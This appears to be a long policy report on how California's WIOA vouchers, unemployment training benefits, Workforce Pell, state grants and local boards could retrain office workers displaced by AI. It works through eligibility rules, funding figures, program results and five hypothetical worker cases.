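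A dislocated worker still has to convince the job center that she needs a course. Staff interview or test her to find out whether she could get a suitable job with job-search help alone, whether she can manage the course, and whether it prepares people for jobs within reach of her home. A suitable job is one that makes her self-sufficient or pays about what she earned before. Meeting just one of these criteria can't be enough, even though the guide introduces them with the words "any of the following," because then anyone able to manage the course would qualify. Pacific Gateway, the Long Beach area's board, has its own version of the criteria and applies them together.

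Caseworkers can approve training for a laid-off worker before she has tried every other option or searched for a job for a fixed period, but they must record why she needs it. The guide forbids boards from adopting a "work first" policy, which treats any job as a good job.

Local procedures can add a lot of work. San Joaquin County WorkNet's *Individual Training Accounts* (2026) requires adults to take three assessments covering basic skills, career interests and readiness for work. They must also research the occupation and visit at least two schools if there is a choice. The case manager reviews the household budget as well, since a person who runs out of rent money halfway through will probably drop out. The completed file goes to a supervisor at least two weeks before the course starts. These steps are reasonable protection against a bad choice, but they prevent a worker from joining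 a course that starts in less than two weeks.

### The provider list and the voucher

A laid-off worker chooses from the state's Eligible Training Provider List, which includes courses at public colleges, private schools and community organizations. EDD's *California Eligible Training Provider List* (2026), the directive that governs the list, lets her pick a course outside her area or outside the state if local policy allows. Local boards can also keep a shorter list with stricter standards.

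To stay on the state list, a course at a private school must meet at least half of these targets:

- At least 50 percent of the students who leave the course have completed it.
- At least 68 percent of its WIOA students are employed in the second quarter after leaving.
- At least 65 percent of them are employed in the fourth quarter.
- Their median earnings in the second quarter are at least $8,000.
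- At least 70 percent of them earn the credential.

These are low standards for someone leaving an office job. A full-time worker on California's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90 an hour earns almost $8,800 a quarter, which is more than the earnings target. A course can also miss both employment targets and stay on the list by meeting the other three. Public colleges must report their results but do not have to meet the targets. A worker should check the cost and performance figures that CalJOBS publishes for listed courses before enrolling, because a listing is weak evidence that a course leads to well-paid work.

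Courses have also dropped off the list for reasons unrelated to quality. The California Legislature's 2025 bill analysis, *SB 275*, reported that EDD had too few staff to review providers within 30 days, and that providers were dropped from the list when it missed the deadline. Some local areas lost all their providers. EDD's new directive should help, because it lets approvals last up to two years and gives the local board and EDD fixed dates for renewing them. But students can still be affected. In San Joaquin, case managers must check the list on the day a course begins, and a participant cannot start if the course is no longer on it.

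The voucher is an individual training account, an agreement by the local board to pay the school. Federal regulations let a state or local board limit its amount and duration, according to *Can the duration and amount of Individual Training Accounts be limited?* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations. Pacific Gateway's *Individual Training Accounts (ITA)*, a policy last revised in December 2022, caps the voucher at $7,500 and generally limits training to 12 months, though managers can approve a larger sum or up to 18 months. The money covers tuition, books, fees and course supplies. A participant normally cannot get a second voucher within two years.

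A worker who can get a Pell grant (the main federal grant for low-income students) or other grant aid must use it before WIOA money, though she does not have to take out a loan. If the course costs $10,000 and the cap is $7,500, she needs to cover the other $2,500 with a scholarship, her severance pay or her savings, unless the board makes an exception. She should also wait for approval before starting, because both Pacific Gateway and San Joaquin require it.

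Boards can also pay for training by contract, without a voucher or a listed course. For example, they may hire a college to train a group of people for an in-demand occupation.

A training voucher does not guarantee a job. San Joaquin's case managers check on participants in the first week of a course and at least every two weeks after that, and job centers help with the job search at the end. The closest thing to a guaranteed placement is customized training, in which an employer commits to hiring people who complete the course. A support agent who doesn't want to spend a year in class could ask about this option and about on-the-job training, in which the worker is hired at the start.

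### Unemployment benefits during training

The voucher pays the school, so the student still needs money for living expenses. People on unemployment benefits normally have to look for work every week and accept suitable offers, which is hard to do during a full-time course. EDD's *California Training Benefits* describes a program that waives these requirements for people in approved training. They keep their weekly payments and continue to certify for them. EDD does not pay for their tuition, books or transportation.

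Regular benefits last at most 26 weeks, so a nine-month course will outlast them. EDD's *Training Extension* offers more weeks at the same rate, but only if the worker tells EDD she is interested before her sixteenth week of payments, or before her balance reaches zero if her claim is shorter than that. She must also start the course before her claim expires. A support agent who filed at the beginning of November would reach her sixteenth week in late February. She does not need to have chosen a course by then, so it is worth contacting EDD as soon as she considers training.

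EDD's *Eligible Training Types for California Training Benefits* lists the training that qualifies. It includes courses the job center arranges through WIOA, registered apprenticeships, and some employer-funded training. Any course on the provider list may also qualify, even for someone without a voucher. A programmer with savings can therefore pay for a listed course himself and still apply to keep his benefits while he studies.

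Arranging an unlisted course is harder. The worker must have been unemployed or only partly employed for at least four weeks, or be unlikely to return to her last job for one of five reasons, such as a company closure, a move or "advancements in technology." She can qualify without citing technology. EDD also checks whether California has too few jobs for her present skills and a growing need for the occupation she wants to enter. The course must be full-time, usually at least 20 hours a week, at an accredited school, and she must be able to finish it within 24 months.

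Approval can also lapse. EDD's *Miscellaneous MI 85*, part of its guidance on deciding claims, requires the school to certify every two weeks that the student is attending and making satisfactory progress. If EDD refuses to approve a course, the student can keep her benefits only by continuing to look for work and accepting a suitable job, even if that means leaving the course. According to EDD's *FAQs*, online courses can qualify on the same terms as other courses.

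### Training through an employer

Workers cannot apply to the Employment Training Panel. The panel signs contracts with sponsors, which can be single employers that pay unemployment insurance tax or groups such as chambers of commerce, trade associations and joint apprenticeship committees. It generally pays only for trainees who complete the training and then stay in the job for about 90 days, earning at least a wage the panel sets. This protects the state from paying for training that doesn't keep people employed, but it gives employers another reason to leave out people whose jobs they plan to cut.

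Local boards can also spend up to 20 percent of their WIOA money for adults and dislocated workers on training current employees. Federal law requires the employer to pay at least 10 percent of the cost if it has 50 or fewer workers, 25 percent if it has 51 to 100, and half if it is larger. San Joaquin County WorkNet's *Incumbent Worker Training* tells staff to consider whether the training makes both the worker and the firm more competitive, and how it affects wages. Staff check the results six months later. The state association promotes this spending as a way to prevent layoffs. It reports that Ventura County's board approached 85 struggling employers and saved 201 jobs, though some of those jobs would presumably have survived anyway.

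Apprenticeships last one to six years. Registered programs qualify for the provider list automatically if they agree to appear on it, and they are exempt from the performance tests. A voucher can pay for the instruction. The hard part for a former marketer or programmer is getting hired, because an apprentice needs a sponsor with a vacancy. First-year wages may also be well below her old salary.

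### College courses and Workforce Pell

Anyone can enroll at a community college without a caseworker. California residents pay a few hundred dollars a semester in tuition, well below most voucher caps, so going without income during a course is usually a bigger problem than the fees. University extension courses cost more. A voucher can pay for one only if it is on the approved list, and an unlisted evening certificate will often fail the full-time test for keeping unemployment benefits. Extension is therefore a better fit for people who still have a job or a working spouse than for most displaced workers.

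Workforce Pell, which LWDA must consider in its recommendations, extends Pell Grants to short courses. Under the U.S. Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), a course must have 150 to 599 hours of instruction and last at least eight weeks but less than 15. That rules out both AI-Ready California, which takes an afternoon, and a typical two-semester certificate. The American Institutes for Research's *Workforce Pell Program Approval Process Steps* (2026) adds that the course must have run for at least a year and must lead to a recognized credential that counts toward further study. If a college designed a new course for displaced marketers this winter, its first students could not use the grant.

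Students qualify on financial need. Granted AI's *Workforce Pell Grant Final Rule* puts the maximum Pell grant for 2026–27 at $7,395, with less for shorter courses. If the usual calculation applies, which treats 900 hours as a full academic year, a student with the greatest need would get about $2,465 for a 300-hour course. The application uses income from two years earlier, so a worker who had a good salary in 2024 may seem too well off to qualify, but a college can take a recent job loss into account.

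The governor and the U.S. Department of Education must both approve each course for Workforce Pell grants. Federal Student Aid's *Eligible Workforce Programs* (2026) made the form for governors available on July 1, the day the grants began. California has been slower than North Carolina, where the Department of Commerce's *NCWorks Commission celebrates first set of state-approved Workforce Pell Programs* (2026) announced 43 state approvals on August 12. Hoodline's *California's Workforce Pell Rush Already Running Late For 2026 Launch* (2026) reported a warning from Daisy Gonzales, who heads the California Student Aid Commission, that students would probably get nothing in July because the state lacked the systems, staff and agreements between agencies. The California Legislature's spring bill analysis, *AB 1534* (2026), describes an approval process in which colleges could not advertise the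 grants before the governor authorized them. No list of approved California courses seems to have come out by early December, so a worker planning a course for January can't count on the money.

California's own grant for vocational students, Cal Grant C, can last up to two years. Students compete for only 7,761 new awards a year, according to *Financial Aid for Workforce Programs* (2026) by TICAS, a nonprofit that studies college affordability. Workforce Pell has no limit on the number of awards, so once California approves courses, every student who qualifies should get a grant.

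### What federal money can buy in AI literacy

Local boards could already spend WIOA money on AI literacy training before Newsom signed the order. Nine months earlier, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Encouraging the Use of Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Funding* (2025) had encouraged them to do so and explained how. A job center can teach AI skills as part of its career services, just as it teaches computer skills. Participants can use vouchers for AI courses on the provider list, and a board can contract with a college or other provider for good courses that are not on the list. The department recommends teaching people how AI works, how to write instructions for it, how to check its output and how to use it safely.

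The career-services option is the simplest for an office worker, because a board could run a two-day workshop for laid-off marketers without issuing vouchers or deciding whether each of them needs training. Boards do not have to offer any of this, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department followed up in February 2026 with an 11-page framework for AI literacy, which is also optional.

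A governor can keep up to 15 percent of a state's WIOA allotments for statewide projects, which the guidance says can include AI training. For example, a governor could use this reserve to test a longer course for former support agents without waiting for the Legislature to create a program.

Some AI literacy training costs the boards nothing. EDD's *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026) advertises a federal course taught by text message for about ten minutes a day over a week. The course does not require a computer and, like AI-Ready California, is meant for beginners.

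### Five workers and the rules

Five invented workers show how much depends on a person's last job.

A customer support agent who lost her job last month has the strongest claim. If her employer laid off 50 people or closed the office, she qualifies as a dislocated worker. Otherwise, an appointment in EDD's reemployment program would be enough to qualify her, and rejection letters might be. In Long Beach she could get up to $7,500 toward a course such as pharmacy technician training, and she could keep her unemployment benefits while she studied. She has about three months left to contact EDD about extending those benefits. If the caseworker decides that she is likely to return to support work, the job center could still serve her through the adult program, which gives priority to people who receive public assistance, have low incomes or have weak basic skills.

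A freelance marketer who has lost her clients is in a worse position, and hers is the only case where the cause of unemployment matters. The rules cover independent contractors and consultants only if they are unemployed because of general economic conditions where they live or a natural disaster. Losing clients to AI does not obviously meet that test. The guide lets boards count self-employment for which local demand is low or declining, so evidence that freelance marketing work has become scarce in her area, whatever the reason, would help her. A voucher could then pay for a course, and WIOA also allows training in running a business. She would have little to live on, because the training benefits program requires an unemployment claim and self-employed people normally don't have one, though a recent job as an employee could give her one. If a single client still pays her for a few hours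 a week, the board may decide that she is not unemployed and send her to the adult program.

The salesperson still has a job at a firm that is adopting AI, and fear of losing it does not make him a dislocated worker. His employer could train him with money from the Employment Training Panel or the local board, but he cannot apply for that money himself. The adult program can serve employed people who need training to keep a job that supports them. He might argue that he will lose his job without better technical skills, but he would probably have low priority. He can take an evening course at his own expense, or a free one in AI literacy. He can apply as a dislocated worker once he receives a layoff notice or his employer announces that the whole office will close within 180 days, even if he is still working.

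The dislocated-worker categories have no income limit and don't exclude graduates, so they don't rule out a programmer who earned $180,000 and has a computer science degree. The preference for people on low incomes applies only in the adult program. His difficulty is showing that he needs training, because a caseworker may conclude from his resume that he can find work without it. Much depends on how the board defines self-sufficiency. The California Workforce Development Board's guide sets a minimum based on local living costs, and a programmer could probably find some job that pays more than that. But the guide also lets boards use a percentage of a dislocated worker's old wage. At 80 percent, his threshold would be $144,000, so an offer of $110,000 would not count against him.

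Even then, $7,500 covers very few courses that lead to jobs at his old salary. It might pay for a certificate in cybersecurity, or for part of the preparation for a licensed trade. His degree makes him ineligible for an ordinary Pell grant. Workforce Pell seems to be open to people with a bachelor's degree but not a graduate degree, though his past income would probably exclude him anyway. The training benefits program may help him most. It could let him keep his unemployment payments while he takes a listed course at his own expense.

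The computer science graduate who has never been hired has not been laid off, so he is not a dislocated worker and could not join a Rapid Reskill program either. He probably has no unemployment claim. According to the career website Big Interview, California's main earnings threshold for a claim is $1,300 in wages in the best quarter of the period that EDD examines. A paid internship might meet that threshold, and he could then claim benefits and apply to keep them during a listed course.

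Otherwise he depends on the adult program, which could give him a voucher but would serve him last unless his income is low. If he is under 25 and has a low income, the youth program may also take him, because boards can admit young people who need extra help finding a job and can define that need themselves. Another certificate may not help much if he already has a degree in the subject. On-the-job training looks more promising, since the board can pay part of his wages while a first employer trains him, if he or the job center can find one willing to hire him.

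## What California's training programs have spent and achieved

A displaced worker can get a training voucher only if her local workforce board still has money to issue one. For dislocated workers, that money comes mainly from a federal WIOA allotment, which rose by a quarter in 2026, but the state's own training grants have fallen to a fraction of their 2022 level.

### The federal allotment

California's dislocated-worker allotment for the program year that began in July 2026 is $259.2 million, up from $206.0 million the year before, according to the Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I* (2026). Total funding for states grew only 0.3 percent, so nearly all of California's gain came from other states' shares. Texas, New York and Florida each lost 9.8 percent.

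The department divides the money by comparing states' numbers of unemployed and long-term unemployed people, and their unemployment above a set threshold. A state's share can rise by at most 30 percent in a year and fall by at most 10 percent. Because the formula compares states with each other, nationwide AI layoffs would leave California's allotment roughly unchanged. The formula also uses old data, with the current allotment based on unemployment between October 2024 and September 2025. On the same schedule, job losses in May 2026 will first affect the money that arrives in July 2027.

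Funding for WIOA's adult program in California fell 8.4 percent, to $149.7 million. The cut is bad for people who depend on the program, such as freelancers and graduates who have never been hired.

The California Employment Development Department (EDD) passes $155.5 million, 60 percent of the dislocated-worker allotment, to the 45 local boards under a formula in federal law. Under the main safeguard, described in EDD's *WIOA Formula Allocations* (2026), each area gets at least 90 percent of its average share over the previous two years. EDD pays for this by trimming the shares of areas that would have gained. A board that has averaged 2 percent of the money will therefore get at least 1.8 percent, or $2.8 million, even if layoffs in its area have almost stopped. The rule keeps job centers open in quiet years, but a board whose area has suddenly lost a lot of technology jobs may get less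 than its unemployment figures would justify.

The state can keep the other 40 percent for rapid response and statewide projects. The governor's reserve for such projects is at most about $85 million this year across all three WIOA programs. The California Workforce Development Board's *Results Achieved Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA)* (2026) lists recent grants from the reserve, including $29.6 million for disadvantaged young adults, $11.0 million for farmworkers and $2.0 million for health care support jobs. None of the programs is for office workers, although one, which places people in supported jobs, can take older workers and the long-term unemployed.

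### State money after the surge

California put more than $2.2 billion into new workforce grants in 2022–23. Newsom's proposal for 2026–27 included more than $250 million in new workforce funds. Adam Echelman of CalMatters got both figures from the state's Department of Finance and reported them in *Newsom Promised to Help Californians Build New Careers*. Echelman also reported that the Workforce Development Board could lose 20 percent of its staff.

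The Department of Finance denies that it cut the board's budget. One of its analysts, Allison Hewitt, told a legislative hearing in April that the board had received a "surge" of grants over the past few years and had spent them, so less was available. State Senator María Elena Durazo, a Los Angeles Democrat, disagreed. She said that if the state proposed no funding, that was in effect the new policy, and "without funding, it's not a reality."

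Hewitt is right about the accounting, since the grants were one-time money that nobody had promised to renew. For a displaced worker, though, Durazo's point matters more. When a one-time grant ends, a nonprofit that used it to hire instructors and case managers has to find other money for them or let them go. Many of the grants from the surge run out in the first half of 2027, so if AI layoffs grow next year, these programs will be closing at the same time.

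Newsom signed the final budget on June 29. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Summary* (2026) lists its training items. The last column below is an interpretation of who could use them.

| Item in the 2026–27 budget | Amount | Use to a laid-off office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce Development Board programs, including hospitality, port work and help for people leaving prison | $18 million, one-time | Little, unless she wants to enter one of the chosen fields |
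| Grants to construction apprenticeships | $18.2 million in 2026–27 | Only if a program takes her on as an apprentice |
| Classroom instruction and other support for apprenticeships, through the colleges | $145.2 million | Only if a program takes her on as an apprentice |
| Community colleges' Strong Workforce Program | $15.8 million, one-time | Some, through vocational courses |
| College credit for prior learning | $37 million, of which $2 million is ongoing | Some, if her experience counts toward a new qualification |
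| Adult Learner Demonstration Project | $9.7 million over three years | Only if she has a low income |

The $18 million for the board is the closest thing in the budget to new retraining money outside colleges and apprenticeships. The money goes largely to named programs, so it is unclear whether it saved any of the board's own jobs. The same budget gives EDD $165.5 million to modernize its benefit systems and call centers, which may help the average laid-off worker more than any of the training items. According to the department's summary, a boom in revenue from the AI industry's growth offset some of the state's shortfall.

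### How many dislocated workers get training

The most recent statewide count that separates training from other help seems to be for the year to June 2023. WIOA's dislocated-worker program served 12,528 Californians that year, and 5,734 of them received training, according to the Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report*. Training cost $20.5 million, or $3,573 per trainee. Career services, such as assessments, counseling and job-search help, cost $50.4 million, about two and a half times as much.

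These numbers are small for a state of California's size. The California Workforce Development Board reports that employers filed 1,506 layoff notices covering 93,273 workers in 2024–25. The training figures cover a different period, but even if all 5,734 trainees had come from layoffs on that scale, they would have been about 6 percent of the workers affected. The notices leave out smaller layoffs, but many of the workers they cover found jobs quickly or never wanted a course.

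The program measures results six months to a year after people leave it:

| Result for dislocated workers | 2022–23 report | 2024–25 report | 2024–25 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed in the second quarter after leaving | 75.3% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Employed in the fourth quarter after leaving | 74.8% | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| Median earnings in the second quarter | $9,782 | $10,850 | $9,500 |
| Earned a credential | 74.4% | 78.0% | 71.5% |

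The employment rate fell by almost five percentage points between the two reports and narrowly missed both targets. The board notes that unemployment in California rose over the period. Earnings rose by 11 percent, though inflation accounts for much of that.

Median quarterly earnings of $10,850 equal $43,400 a year. A former support agent might consider that a recovery, but a programmer would probably have lost more than half of his pay. The median covers everyone with a job, including people who received only job-search help, so it does not show what trainees earned. The published tables also do not break down results by the job a person lost or found, so they cannot be used to look up how former marketers did, for example.

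The results are also old. The board says the employment rate for the second quarter covers people who left the programs between July 2022 and June 2023. It may have carried those dates over from the previous year's report, because the federal schedule suggests the rate covers people who left a year later. In either case, the people counted were looking for work well before the layoffs that prompted the order.

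The older report does break the results down by age. Among people aged 45 to 54, 76.1 percent were employed in the second quarter after leaving the program, almost exactly the same as among those aged 25 to 44. The rate dropped to 60.7 percent for people aged 60 and over. This suggests that a marketer laid off at 50 is more likely to find some job than one laid off at 62. The report also classifies 64 percent of participants as low-income, although the dislocated-worker program has no income limit. Well-paid office workers have apparently been a small share of participants, and local boards may have little experience with them.

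### Trucks, clinics and for-profit schools

The courses people take better show what training the system usually provides. CalMatters (2024) examined several years of state data on training subsidies for low-income and unemployed adults and found that truck driving was the most popular program, followed by medical or nursing assisting. More than a quarter of trainees between 2018 and 2023 went to for-profit trucking schools. CalMatters put the total number of trainees at up to 12,700, which is hard to reconcile with the federal count of 5,734 dislocated workers trained in a single year, so its data may cover only some kinds of training.

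Medical and nursing assistants earned less than $30,000 in the year after graduating. That is under $7,500 a quarter, below even the provider list's low target of $8,000. Truck driving pays better, but new drivers usually have to start with long-haul work, which can mean 80 to 100 hours a week and weeks away from home. Most quit within a year. Abby Snay, then deputy secretary at LWDA, told CalMatters that "these jobs are a concern."

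About half of the people with subsidies went to for-profit schools. One reason is that local boards want short courses and records of each student's later earnings. Los Angeles County typically refers people only to programs that take less than six months, and an official there said that many colleges don't want to go through the approval process or can't fit it around their semesters. Some public colleges also decline to teach subjects that lead to poor jobs. The Los Angeles Community College District offers no truck driving course because it would have to prove to the state that the job was high-skill and high-wage.

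In a related investigation, CalMatters found that 75 of the nearly 120 for-profit schools with at least four subsidized students had faced disciplinary action, for anything from unpaid state fees to falsified records. Some of the violations were minor, and a disciplinary record does not prove that the teaching was bad. According to Echelman, EDD had broken its own policy by letting local agencies send students to schools under investigation, and it removed four of them from its list only after CalMatters asked about them. Oversight of trucking schools still looks weak, since CalMatters (2026) reported in February that nearly 200 of them were operating without a license.

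Kiana Munoz took a medical assistant course in Los Angeles County when its cheapest version cost more than $10,000. She went to about ten interviews, and each employer turned her down because she did not speak Spanish. She took a job at Sears instead, and more than six years later she still owed the school over $5,500. Munoz had come straight from high school, but a laid-off support agent could make the same mistake if she enrolls without finding out what local clinics require besides the certificate.

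Language models can't do most of the work of truck drivers or nursing assistants, so training courses for both jobs might pass LWDA's review if it judged courses mainly by whether AI threatens the occupation. But neither job is an obvious next step for someone who has spent ten years in marketing.

California can't easily tell which courses work because it has been slow to collect the data. In 2022, the Legislature passed a bill by Senator Richard Roth requiring the state's labor agencies to record whether subsidized students work in the field they trained for, and to follow them beyond the first year. An official at the Labor and Workforce Development Agency said in 2024 that this would cost more than $25 million and would begin only if the governor funded it. The Workforce Development Board also runs a dashboard that compares programs by employment and wages. The 2025 edition should cover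 people who left programs up to June 2023, but the board had not drafted the tables by early 2026 because its technical team was busy modernizing the system. National figures suggest that the missing data matter, since training-related employment in the adult program was only 37.4 percent in 2024–25, according to the Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report* (2025).

### The order's own figures

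The order cites much larger numbers: 674,000 earn-and-learn places and 142,000 people trained through Jobs First, the state's regional economic development program. Earn-and-learn programs pay people while they train, and most trainees need an employer to take them on.

The 674,000 is almost certainly a running total. In December 2025, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California advances Jobs First agenda, expands career pathways and worker protections statewide* (2025) said that the state had served over 600,000 people through earn-and-learn programs since 2019, including more than 233,000 in registered apprenticeships. The order's figure appears to be the same count a few months later, and averages roughly 90,000 people a year over a little more than seven years. It counts people whom programs have already served, so it does not show how many places are open to people who lose their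 jobs now.

The 142,000 figure is hard to interpret because the governor's office does not say who counts as trained, how long the training lasted or how many of the trainees had been out of work. The office says Jobs First trains workers in all 13 of its economic regions and targets growing industries such as construction, health care, clean energy and aerospace. Some trainees may have been laid-off office workers, but the program was not designed for them.

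The same release shows that much of the state's training goes to people who already have jobs. In 2025, the Employment Training Panel approved contracts to train 70,544 workers, about twelve times the number of dislocated workers who received WIOA training in 2022–23. The two groups received different kinds of training, since most of the panel's trainees will have taken short courses at work. But an office worker in California has historically been far more likely to receive publicly funded training before a layoff than after one.

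### High road training partnerships

California has tried to do better than trucking schools with its high road training partnerships, which give grants to groups of employers, unions and training providers to prepare people for jobs with decent pay, benefits and prospects of promotion. Employers are supposed to have a stake in the result. The state started the partnerships on a small scale around 2014 and put hundreds of millions of dollars into them in 2021 and 2022.

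Results have been mixed, according to Echelman. The Shirley Ware Education Center, a nonprofit founded in Oakland, has received more than $40 million in state workforce money since 2017 and used its high road grants to help over 5,500 workers find better jobs, mostly in health care. If all the money went to those workers, that is about $7,300 each, a reasonable price for a real promotion. Other grants produced little. One was supposed to train workers at Proterra, an electric vehicle company that closed before the training could begin.

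Proterra's failure shows the risk of tying training to a single employer, not a lack of interest among workers, who never had a chance to take part. The same could happen if an office employer won a grant to retrain its sales staff and then decided halfway through to cut their jobs. A grant to a partnership of several employers would be safer.

The number of organizations ready to run a program also limits what the state can achieve with training money. In the latest health care round, 58 groups applied and the California Workforce Development Board could fund only 10, at a total of $24.2 million. When it offered $19 million to train people to cap old oil wells, it received two applications and awarded $7.6 million to one of them. Displaced marketers and programmers have no equivalent to the unions, hospitals and nonprofits with years of practice running health care training, so a new fund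 for them might struggle to find good applicants in its first year.

Even the health care grants would not help many people from outside the industry. Their rules require projects to move entry-level health workers into better jobs, so a former support agent would first have to get hired as an aide or receptionist.

### The oil workers

California's closest precedent for retraining people from one declining field is its fund for displaced oil and gas workers. The state created the fund as a pilot in 2022, after refineries in Martinez and Santa Maria had closed, and awarded $27.8 million to five organizations. The organizations could spend the money on education, training, job-search help and other support to move workers into jobs at comparable wages.

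By May 2026, about two-thirds of the way through its grant period, the fund had served 518 people and spent $4.8 million, or 17 percent of the awards. The California State Assembly's *AB 2157* (2026), a bill analysis, gives the program's goal as helping 1,700 people by the end, so the fund had reached 30 percent of its goal. Echelman used the analysis's 1,700 figure but described it as the number of workers who could benefit, which makes it seem that 70 percent of those eligible stayed away.

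The rate of take-up is unknown because nobody has published a count of eligible workers. According to Assemblymember Connolly's office (2026), over 600 full-time workers lost their jobs in the two early closures, along with between 250 and 2,500 contract workers. More than 300 full-time workers then lost their jobs when Phillips 66 closed its Los Angeles refinery in late 2025. Based on those figures, the fund has reached between 15 and 45 percent of the people affected, not counting workers at the Valero refinery in Benicia or in the Kern County oil fields.

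Slow administration explains at least part of the shortfall. The grants began in August 2024, at least three years after the first closures. By then, someone who lost a refinery job in Martinez in 2020 had either found other work or struggled for years. People laid off after the money was in place had a better chance of using it. Laurie Wallace, who had been a process technician at Phillips 66 for over 20 years, told Local News Matters (2026) that the program "was a lifeline" and had let her finish an associate degree. She was speaking in support of extending the fund, and her experience may not be typical, but it shows that a mid-career worker can use such a program if it exists at the time of the layoff.

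Pay is another obstacle. The State Building and Construction Trades Council, which opposed the extension, called the fund a "poor use of public funds" for highly paid workers. The council has its own interests in the matter, but the problem is real. Few jobs that a refinery operator or a programmer could get after a short course pay as well as their old ones, so they may reasonably prefer to keep looking for the same kind of work.

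Refinery workers should be easier to reach than office workers. They worked at a handful of large sites and had long notice of closure, and many belonged to a union that could tell them about the program. A fund for displaced support agents would have to find people at hundreds of employers, many of them working from home and few in a union. Its administrators should expect low enrollment in the first year or two, and it would be better to have grants in place before a big layoff than to design them afterward.

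Newsom signed the extension on September 20, 2026. The law removes the program's end date but lets EDD run it only when the Legislature provides money (CalMatters, 2026). The bill's author had requested $40 million, which does not appear among the main training items in the enacted budget. An earlier version of the bill would have required the University of California, Berkeley, to evaluate the pilot, including how quickly it delivered help and how many people it supported. Legislators dropped that requirement, so the state may never learn lessons from the pilot that could help the next group of displaced workers.

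### Local boards with technology workers

Of California's local boards, NOVAworks, which covers much of Silicon Valley, is the most likely to have retrained laid-off technology staff in large numbers. Neither it nor any other board in the state seems to have published results by former occupation, so some programs may work well for office workers without anyone but their participants knowing.

Los Angeles County's *WDB Quarterly Report* is typical of how boards report. It lists 3,104 people served by the county's job centers in three WIOA programs, based on accountability reports from the middle of 2024–25, and divides them by characteristics such as veteran status, disability, homelessness and low income. The Pomona Valley center served 569 people, and the West Los Angeles center, in an area with many technology and media offices, served 136. That pattern is consistent with a system that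 mostly serves poorer workers, although the City of Los Angeles has its own board, which also covers part of the West Los Angeles area.

Boards could improve their reporting without a new system. EDD already has claimants' last occupations for its AI tracker. A board could add one column to its quarterly report showing how many people from each of the four office occupations had enrolled, trained and found work.

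### How many office workers the money could train

The $259.2 million allotment pays to train far fewer people than the about 72,500 it could cover if all of it went to training at the 2022–23 cost of $3,573 per person. The state keeps 40 percent of the money, and local boards have to pay for job centers, caseworkers and job-search help before they can buy any courses.

A more realistic calculation needs four assumptions:

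- **Money:** local boards receive $155.5 million and spend one year's allocation in one year, although they are allowed two.
- **Share spent on training:** state law sets a minimum of 30 percent. The California Employment Development Department's *Report on the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Program Funding Availability* explains that boards can meet up to 10 points of this with other resources, such as Pell grants, so they might spend as little as 20 percent of their own money.
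- **Cost per trainee:** $3,573, the 2022–23 average, or $7,500, the Long Beach area's usual cap on a voucher. Office workers aiming for decent pay will often need courses nearer the cap.
- **Office workers' share:** a quarter of trainees come from the four office occupations. This is a guess, since no public figure exists.

| Share of local money spent on training | Trainees at $3,573 | Trainees at $7,500 | Of whom office workers |
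|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent ($31.1 million) | 8,700 | 4,100 | 1,000 to 2,200 |
| 30 percent ($46.7 million) | 13,100 | 6,200 | 1,600 to 3,300 |

The dislocated-worker allotment could therefore train between 1,000 and 3,300 office workers in a year. At the higher cost, an average local board could buy about 140 vouchers for dislocated workers of every kind. Meta laid off 8,000 people worldwide in May. Putting that many Californians through a $7,500 course would cost $60 million, more than the boards would spend on training for everyone under the 30 percent assumption.

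Boards could pay for another 2,100 courses at $7,500 each by shifting ten percentage points of their spending from career services to training. Bob Lanter, a former advocate for the boards, warned in 2024 that a federal bill requiring more spending on training could backfire, and argued for looking at how many people get help and what kind. He has a point, because many laid-off office workers need a few weeks of competent job-search help, which comes out of the same budget, more than they need a course. A tenth of the governor's statewide reserve would pay to train about 1,100 more people at $7,500 each.

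Cheaper courses would make the largest difference. A year at a community college might cost a board $1,500, including books and supplies. At that price, $46.7 million would cover about 31,000 people. Colleges would have to offer enough places at convenient times, and students would still need money to live on that year.

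## What employment data show about the four office occupations

Training places for 1,000 to 3,300 office workers a year could be plenty or far too few, depending on how many such workers are losing jobs to AI. California's best evidence, the AI-Unemployment Tracker, shows no statewide rise in unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI, although claims rose among college graduates and in the Bay Area.

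### The AI-Unemployment Tracker

People who file for unemployment benefits pick their last occupation from a drop-down menu. Nobody verifies that choice, which determines the exposure score attached to the claim. The tracker's monthly count includes claims that people reopen after a period of work, so one person can appear more than once in a year.

In the first report on this data, Hyman and colleagues found that claims from occupations with high, moderate and low exposure had moved roughly in parallel since 2019, except during the pandemic months. They saw no visible change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Highly exposed occupations' share of claims rose from 27.8 percent in 2017–19 to 30.3 percent in 2023–25, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase.

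College graduates are an exception. Monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree and a highly exposed job rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, then fell to about 16,000 by May 2026. Claims from highly exposed occupations in the Bay Area rose by over 50 percent after ChatGPT came out and stayed elevated compared with the rest of the state.

AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The rise among graduates peaked in 2023, when language models were much weaker than they are now, and about two-thirds of it had disappeared by this May. In the Bay Area, claimants' average exposure score began climbing several months before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut staff, which fits the 2023 peak better than AI does. Hyman and colleagues find the still-elevated claims in 2025 and 2026 harder to explain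 without AI, but they don't conclusively attribute them to it.

The researchers also tested the tracker on six large employers that announced AI-driven layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Staff at these employers filed about 100 claims a week before the layoffs. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among people in highly exposed occupations, and about 58 percent of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. This is good evidence that laid-off office workers claim benefits, but it doesn't show that the tracker can distinguish AI layoffs from others, because cutting the same jobs to save money would have caused the same jump.

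The California Policy Lab has described every monthly change in claims since June as within the normal range. Its *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reports that, using the potential measure of exposure, claims from highly exposed occupations averaged about 52,300 a month in June and 49,800 in October, the latest month available, published on November 12. Using the observed measure, claims fell from about 70,300 to 64,500. Part of the decline may be seasonal, because the lab adjusted October's averages for the time of year but not September's.

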